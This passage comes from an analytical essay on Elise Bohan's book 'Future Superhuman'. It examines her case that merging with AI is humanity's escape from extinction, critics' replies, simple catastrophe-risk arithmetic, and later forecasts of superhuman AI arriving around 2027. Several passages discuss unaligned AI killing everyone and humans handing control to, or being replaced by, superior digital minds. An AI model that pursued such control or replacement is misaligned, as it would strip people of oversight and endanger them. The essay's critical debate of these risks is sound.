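But a threshold has to produce something new and more complex, so disruption alone isn't enough. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years and upset almost every part of life, but it isn't one of Christian's eight thresholds. Bohan's candidate is the convergence of humans and machines. How far that goes will depend on what engineers and doctors can build and how many people want it.

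## Future Superhuman and the claim that this century is decisive

In her first book, *Future Superhuman: Our transhuman lives in a make-or-break century* (2022), Bohan argues that people should want that convergence because the alternative is extinction. Her publisher, UNSW Press, describes the choice as a superhuman future "or, if we blunder, extinction", and says the only way out of the present dangers "is up".

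Bohan uses "superhuman" to describe a posthuman future that has turned out well. In a passage quoted in *AI, AI, Oh??*, Mudford's long and mostly hostile review, she imagines people merging with artificial intelligence, conquering ageing and becoming so much more than human that they would count as posthuman. "In its best incarnation, we might call this kind of future superhuman," she writes. Anyone who predicts a superhuman future is therefore predicting a good outcome as well as new technology.

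### The argument in five steps

Bohan's 2022 interviews and the passages Mudford quotes contain an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains evolved for life in the Palaeolithic, the Old Stone Age, and have hardly changed since. (Deep time)
2. People with these brains now run a civilisation that has nuclear weapons, and they are adding cheap engineered pathogens and advanced AI. (Present-day risk)
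3. They can't go on like this for much longer without a disaster. (Present-day risk)
4. To avoid disaster, the world needs more intelligence than humans have. (Present-day risk)
5. So a superhuman future is the likely course, and the most sustainable one. (Conclusion)

Future Superhuman uses deep time only at the start of its argument, and only a small part of the history Bohan usually tells. The argument begins in the Palaeolithic, about 3.3 million years ago, so it covers less than a thousandth of the time since the Big Bang. A reader could accept every step without knowing Big History's eight thresholds.

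Bohan's conclusion combines a forecast with a recommendation. She told Booktopia in *Read a Q&A with Elise Bohan, author of Future Superhuman* (2022) that superhumanity is "the likely (and most sustainable) direction to aim for". A greater danger of self-destruction supports the recommendation, because it gives people more reason to look for a way out, but it weakens the forecast by making them less likely to reach one. If humans steer their future as badly as she says, extinction looks more likely than superhumanity.

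Bohan supports her claim about human brains mostly with evidence from politics. She told RNZ that humans are "very limited ape-brained creatures" who were not designed to operate at a global scale or to handle global diplomacy well, and gave the slow response to climate change as the best example. Mudford replies that people no longer live as they did in the Palaeolithic and have adapted to ways of living they invented. Bohan could agree, because habits can change while brains stay the same.

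But changed habits may be enough. Flying has become far safer since the 1950s without any improvement in pilots' brains, because airlines and regulators investigate crashes and share what they learn. The United States and the Soviet Union helped to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. Governments have cut the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. These are cases of collective learning, the idea Bohan takes from Christian, and they suggest that different institutions can greatly change the level of danger even when brains stay the same. Nobody can learn from an extinction the way airlines learned from crashes, however, so her worry about the largest risks is more reasonable than her general contempt for the ape brain.

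### How long can luck last?

Bohan thinks people "got very lucky" in the Cold War and can't sit on such powerful technology indefinitely. A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not hers, shows what is right about this. Suppose that every year carries the same probability, p, of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. The chance of such a catastrophe within n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first two rows of the table use this formula. In the last row, the yearly risk falls over time.

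| Yearly risk | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, constant | 18% | 63% |
| 1%, constant | 63% | 99% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years | 18% | 18% |

Small risks add up, so Bohan is right that a civilisation can't live with them for ever. Nobody knows the yearly risk, and we can't work it out from having survived so far. If it had been 1%, the chance of getting through the first 70 years of nuclear weapons would have been 49%. At 0.2%, it would have been 87%. People would have needed to be very lucky only if the risk had been something like 5% a year, which gives a 3% chance of survival.

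The last row is a problem for her argument. If the yearly risk falls fast enough, the total risk hardly rises after the first century, and civilisation can last. So the calculation supports reducing the yearly risk urgently, but it doesn't favour any particular method. Arms treaties, faster vaccines and stricter control of laboratories might work, and so might superhuman intelligence.

AI might also raise the risk. UNSW Press lists "unaligned AI", meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, alongside nuclear weapons and pathogens as one of the dangers that make more technology necessary. If AI halved a yearly risk of 0.2% from everything else but added 0.3% of its own, the total would double to 0.4% a year. The chance of catastrophe within a century would then rise from 18% to 33%.

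Bohan told RNZ that AI could be the best or the worst thing that ever happened to humanity, and that releasing machines whose decisions people can't fully understand "comes with inherent dangers". But she thinks standing still is dangerous too. People already face problems they can't solve, she argues, so there is "no doubt that we need more intelligence than we currently wield".

That reply makes sense if AI is a gamble people take once. If it carries a one-off 10% risk of catastrophe but afterwards cuts the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.02%, the total risk over a century falls from 18% to 12%, so the gamble is worth taking. With a one-off risk of 20%, the total would be 22%, and people who cared only about this century should refuse. Over 500 years, even the 20% gamble is worth taking, because the total risk is 28% instead of 63%. Taking a long view of the future, rather than of the past,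 can therefore change the answer.

Both comparisons leave out the option of waiting. Fifty more years at 0.2% a year would carry a risk of about 10%. If researchers used those years to cut the danger of AI from 20% to 5%, waiting would be safer than taking the risk now, whether the comparison covers one century or five. Bohan needs to show that such a delay is impossible or wouldn't help. Rivalry between companies and governments may make it impossible, but that is a claim about present politics.

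### Is intelligence what people lack?

Mudford thinks Bohan has misdiagnosed the problem. Governments knew decades ago that they should cut greenhouse gas emissions, and they had good advice on how to do it. They delayed for several reasons, including the profits from fossil fuels and agriculture. He writes that they lacked the "will to change", and that a machine that gives better advice won't supply it.

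He's right about the history, but better technology can reduce how much will people need. Many people who would never have made a sacrifice for the climate have bought solar panels because they were cheap. Bohan expects AI to speed up the discovery of drugs and materials and to find new ways to farm and manufacture. Any of these might make a good policy cheap enough to adopt.

In a passage from the book that Mudford quotes, Bohan also says people will need help from minds that are "less tribal, myopic and self-interested than our own", and calls inventing them the most crucial task of the century. Such minds could make up for a lack of will only if people let them make decisions, or at least followed their advice even when it required sacrifices. Mudford doubts that people would hand over control. He adds that if everyone could agree on and accept a single beneficial AI, they could almost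 certainly solve their other problems without it. That goes a little too far, since a few companies and governments might agree on AI safety even when 200 countries can't agree on emissions. But Bohan's remedy does require some of the cooperation that she says Palaeolithic brains are bad at.

Bohan quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that the good guys must build safe AI on their first try while others work on the easier problem of building AI without regard to safety. She told RNZ that she would rather have people like Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos in charge of some of this technology than any world leader, because they have some understanding of what they are releasing. That understanding is a real advantage, but her case against politicians was that Palaeolithic brains are short-sighted and tribal. Musk and Bezos have such brains too, and technical knowledge doesn't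 correct those flaws.

Bohan's other remedy for short-sightedness is longer life. According to Mudford, she expects that people who might live for centuries will give more weight to distant consequences because they could suffer them personally. This is plausible up to a point, but many 30-year-olds save too little for a retirement they expect to reach. A dictator who never aged would also be a new long-term problem.

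Mudford asks whether humanity has been saved at all if a superior species rules or replaces it. Bohan told Booktopia that a superhuman future would preserve what we love most about humanity, which she listed as "sentience, intelligence, exploration, curiosity, and innovation". In the book she expects a "post-biological" world of digital minds and bodies. Her list implies that humanity could be saved even if it were replaced, because machines could have every quality on it. Readers who care about those qualities wherever they occur may agree. Those who started the book worried about their grandchildren could fairly say that she has changed the subject from saving people to preserving their qualities.

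### Jobs, lovers and babies

Much of *Future Superhuman* is about everyday life. Bohan told Booktopia that the "old life scripts" for work, dating, having children and finding meaning seem to be crumbling fast. She attributed this to "a major evolutionary transition". She expects the nine-to-five job to decline, economic growth to depend less on human labour, birth rates to keep falling and people to take AI lovers and friends.

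Economists and demographers usually study these changes separately. Bohan treats them as stages of a succession in which machines take over work and then companionship, and digital minds multiply as people have fewer babies. Mudford retells her story of Mia, an only child whose virtual friend, Alexa, is a future version of Amazon's voice assistant. Alexa learns Mia's interests, becomes her confidant and may become her life partner. Mudford thinks a companion who never disagrees would soon become boring. In 2022 he also doubted that AI was anywhere near human conversation, but Bohan has turned out to be right about that, and millions of people now talk to AI companions.

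The dates don't fit a single cause, however. French birth rates began to fall before 1800, and by the late 1970s, when hardly any Italian women owned a computer, they were having too few children to replace the population. AI companions may push birth rates down further, which researchers could test by comparing places that adopted them early with places that adopted them late. But the decline that began before AI companions would still need its own explanation.

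The frame also treats some local habits as universal. The Sydney Arts Guide calls transhumanism "a very white, western-based movement" and objects to Bohan's claim that women spend twice as much as men on their looks because they need to find a partner. The reviewer asks whether Bohan consulted the women of Papua New Guinea about how long their men devote to elaborate headdresses. The same complaint applies to the nine-to-five, since more than half of the world's workers have informal jobs and many never had that routine to lose. It doesn't apply to birth rates, which have fallen steeply in Iran, Brazil and Bangladesh as well as in Europe.

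The review also criticises the sourcing. The book has chapter notes but no footnotes or index, and the reviewer found the notes "indecipherable" when looking for a reference. Mudford says Bohan cites a number of studies on the benefits of robot companions, so the book does offer evidence. But few readers know enough about both nuclear war and dating to judge the claims themselves, so it is important that they can trace each one to its source.

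### Did the transhuman era begin with the Pill?

Mary Harrington, a columnist at the online magazine UnHerd, accepts Bohan's view that the transhuman era has begun but thinks it has gone badly. In January 2023 the two held a debate that UnHerd released as *The transhumanism debate* (2023). In her opening remarks, Harrington (2023) dates the era to the contraceptive pill, which became legal in America in 1960 and in Britain in 1961. She argues that earlier medicine tried to repair what had gone wrong, whereas the Pill interrupts normal fertility for the sake of individual freedom. By this standard, nearly every adult woman in the developed world is already a transhumanist.

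Harrington concludes from six decades of results that when technology removes a natural limit, a market tends to replace the old social rules. The Pill led to a "sexual marketplace" in which well-placed people do well and poor or trafficked women are more likely to become commodities. Fertility clinics already trade in eggs, sperm and the use of women's wombs, and the sellers are not rich. She predicts that a cure for ageing would be prohibitively expensive and help powerful people keep their power.

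Harrington's main example, the Pill, doesn't support her prediction about price, because it is cheap in most countries and free in Britain. Commercial surrogacy supports the prediction better, because it depends on another person's body, which no factory can make cheaper. A treatment for ageing that came as a tablet might spread like the Pill, while one that needed young people's plasma could produce the exploitation she fears. Harrington also judges the Pill against the utopia some feminists hoped for. Its record looks much better when compared with the 1950s, when many women had little control over how many children they bore.

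Her deeper objection is about moral protection. She quotes Bohan's phrase "ape-brained meatsacks" and asks what reason anyone could have, if that is what people are, to object to a market in organs or to infanticide. She says those practices repel us only because we hold a humanist view of what a person is. Bohan had told RNZ the year before that transhumanists keep the aims of humanism and add new tools. Bohan could reasonably reply that a low opinion of human brains doesn't commit anyone to a low opinion of human worth. Doctors know how badly bodies work and still protect their patients, and people protect babies, who can't reason at all, because babies can suffer.

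Harrington would have a stronger case if a being's worth depended on its intelligence, because less intelligent beings would then matter less. Bohan sometimes sounds close to this view, as when she told Booktopia that what excited her most about a superhuman future was "the proliferation of higher forms of intelligence". But she puts sentience first on her list of things worth preserving, and valuing sentience would protect the worth of ordinary humans however intelligent their successors became.

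### From a couple of decades to less than ten years

In the same June 2022 interview, Bohan said that "every model that we have" points to a big paradigm shift this century, something like the arrival of computers smarter than people. Big History scholars are more divided than that. Modis expects change to slow, and Voros thinks a long decline in energy is the most probable future. Such a decline would also be a big shift, but if Bohan's claim includes it, the claim doesn't support a forecast of superhuman machines. She may have been thinking only of models of computing power, which she had just mentioned.

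Bohan's expectations changed sharply at about this time. In *The transhuman era*, an essay for *Griffith Review*, Bohan (2023) recalls thinking about AI one summer's day in England in 2022 and wondering, "Did I really have less than ten years to live?" She had long expected AI to saturate the world, but had felt insulated by "the buffer of a couple of decades".

Big History can't explain why Bohan's estimate moved from decades to years between that spring and summer. The 13.8 billion years it covers hadn't changed, so the cause must have been more recent. Studying that history may have prepared her to take AI seriously, but she couldn't have learned from it when to expect AI.

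In an extract on *Griffith Review*'s author page, Bohan acknowledges that her story has much in common with creation myths and religious tales of transcendence, with AI as the all-knowing force and digital immortality as a kind of salvation. The resemblance doesn't make the story false, but a tale of destruction or salvation leaves little room for outcomes in between, such as a century of powerful AI, some terrible accidents and people who remain human.

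The essay also bears on how Bohan treats her critics. In the preface to *Future Superhuman*, she invited readers who felt uncomfortable to ask whether they were really afraid. Mudford objects that this targets the critics instead of their criticisms, although Bohan also says she is "all ears" for solid counterarguments. A year later, she described her own tears at the thought of AI. Her fear is no reason to reject her forecast, and the same standard should apply to her readers' objections.

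She seems to have published little on the subject since. FUTURES Podcast's *Our Superhuman Future w/ Elise Bohan, Prof. Steve Fuller & Anders Sandberg* (2023) came out almost three months after the essay, but the host had recorded it that February.

Forecasters who study AI directly have since arrived at even shorter timescales. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known "AI 2027" scenario. In November 2026 they forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Months earlier, the group member who expected the superhuman researcher soonest had given it a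 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of their original scenario. Their reasoning does not use thresholds or milestones from the history of life.

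These forecasts make the first half of Bohan's fear look well founded, since ten years from that summer's day is 2032. The second half, that AI would then kill her, needs separate evidence, because forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive don't show how likely it is to kill everyone. If it had a 90% chance of arriving by 2032, and a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone by then if it did arrive, her chance of dying from it by that date would be 9%. If the chance of it killing everyone were one in two, hers would be 45%.

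The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work down by much, whereas Bohan's 2019 forecast did not make clear whether a deliberate slowdown would count as a setback.
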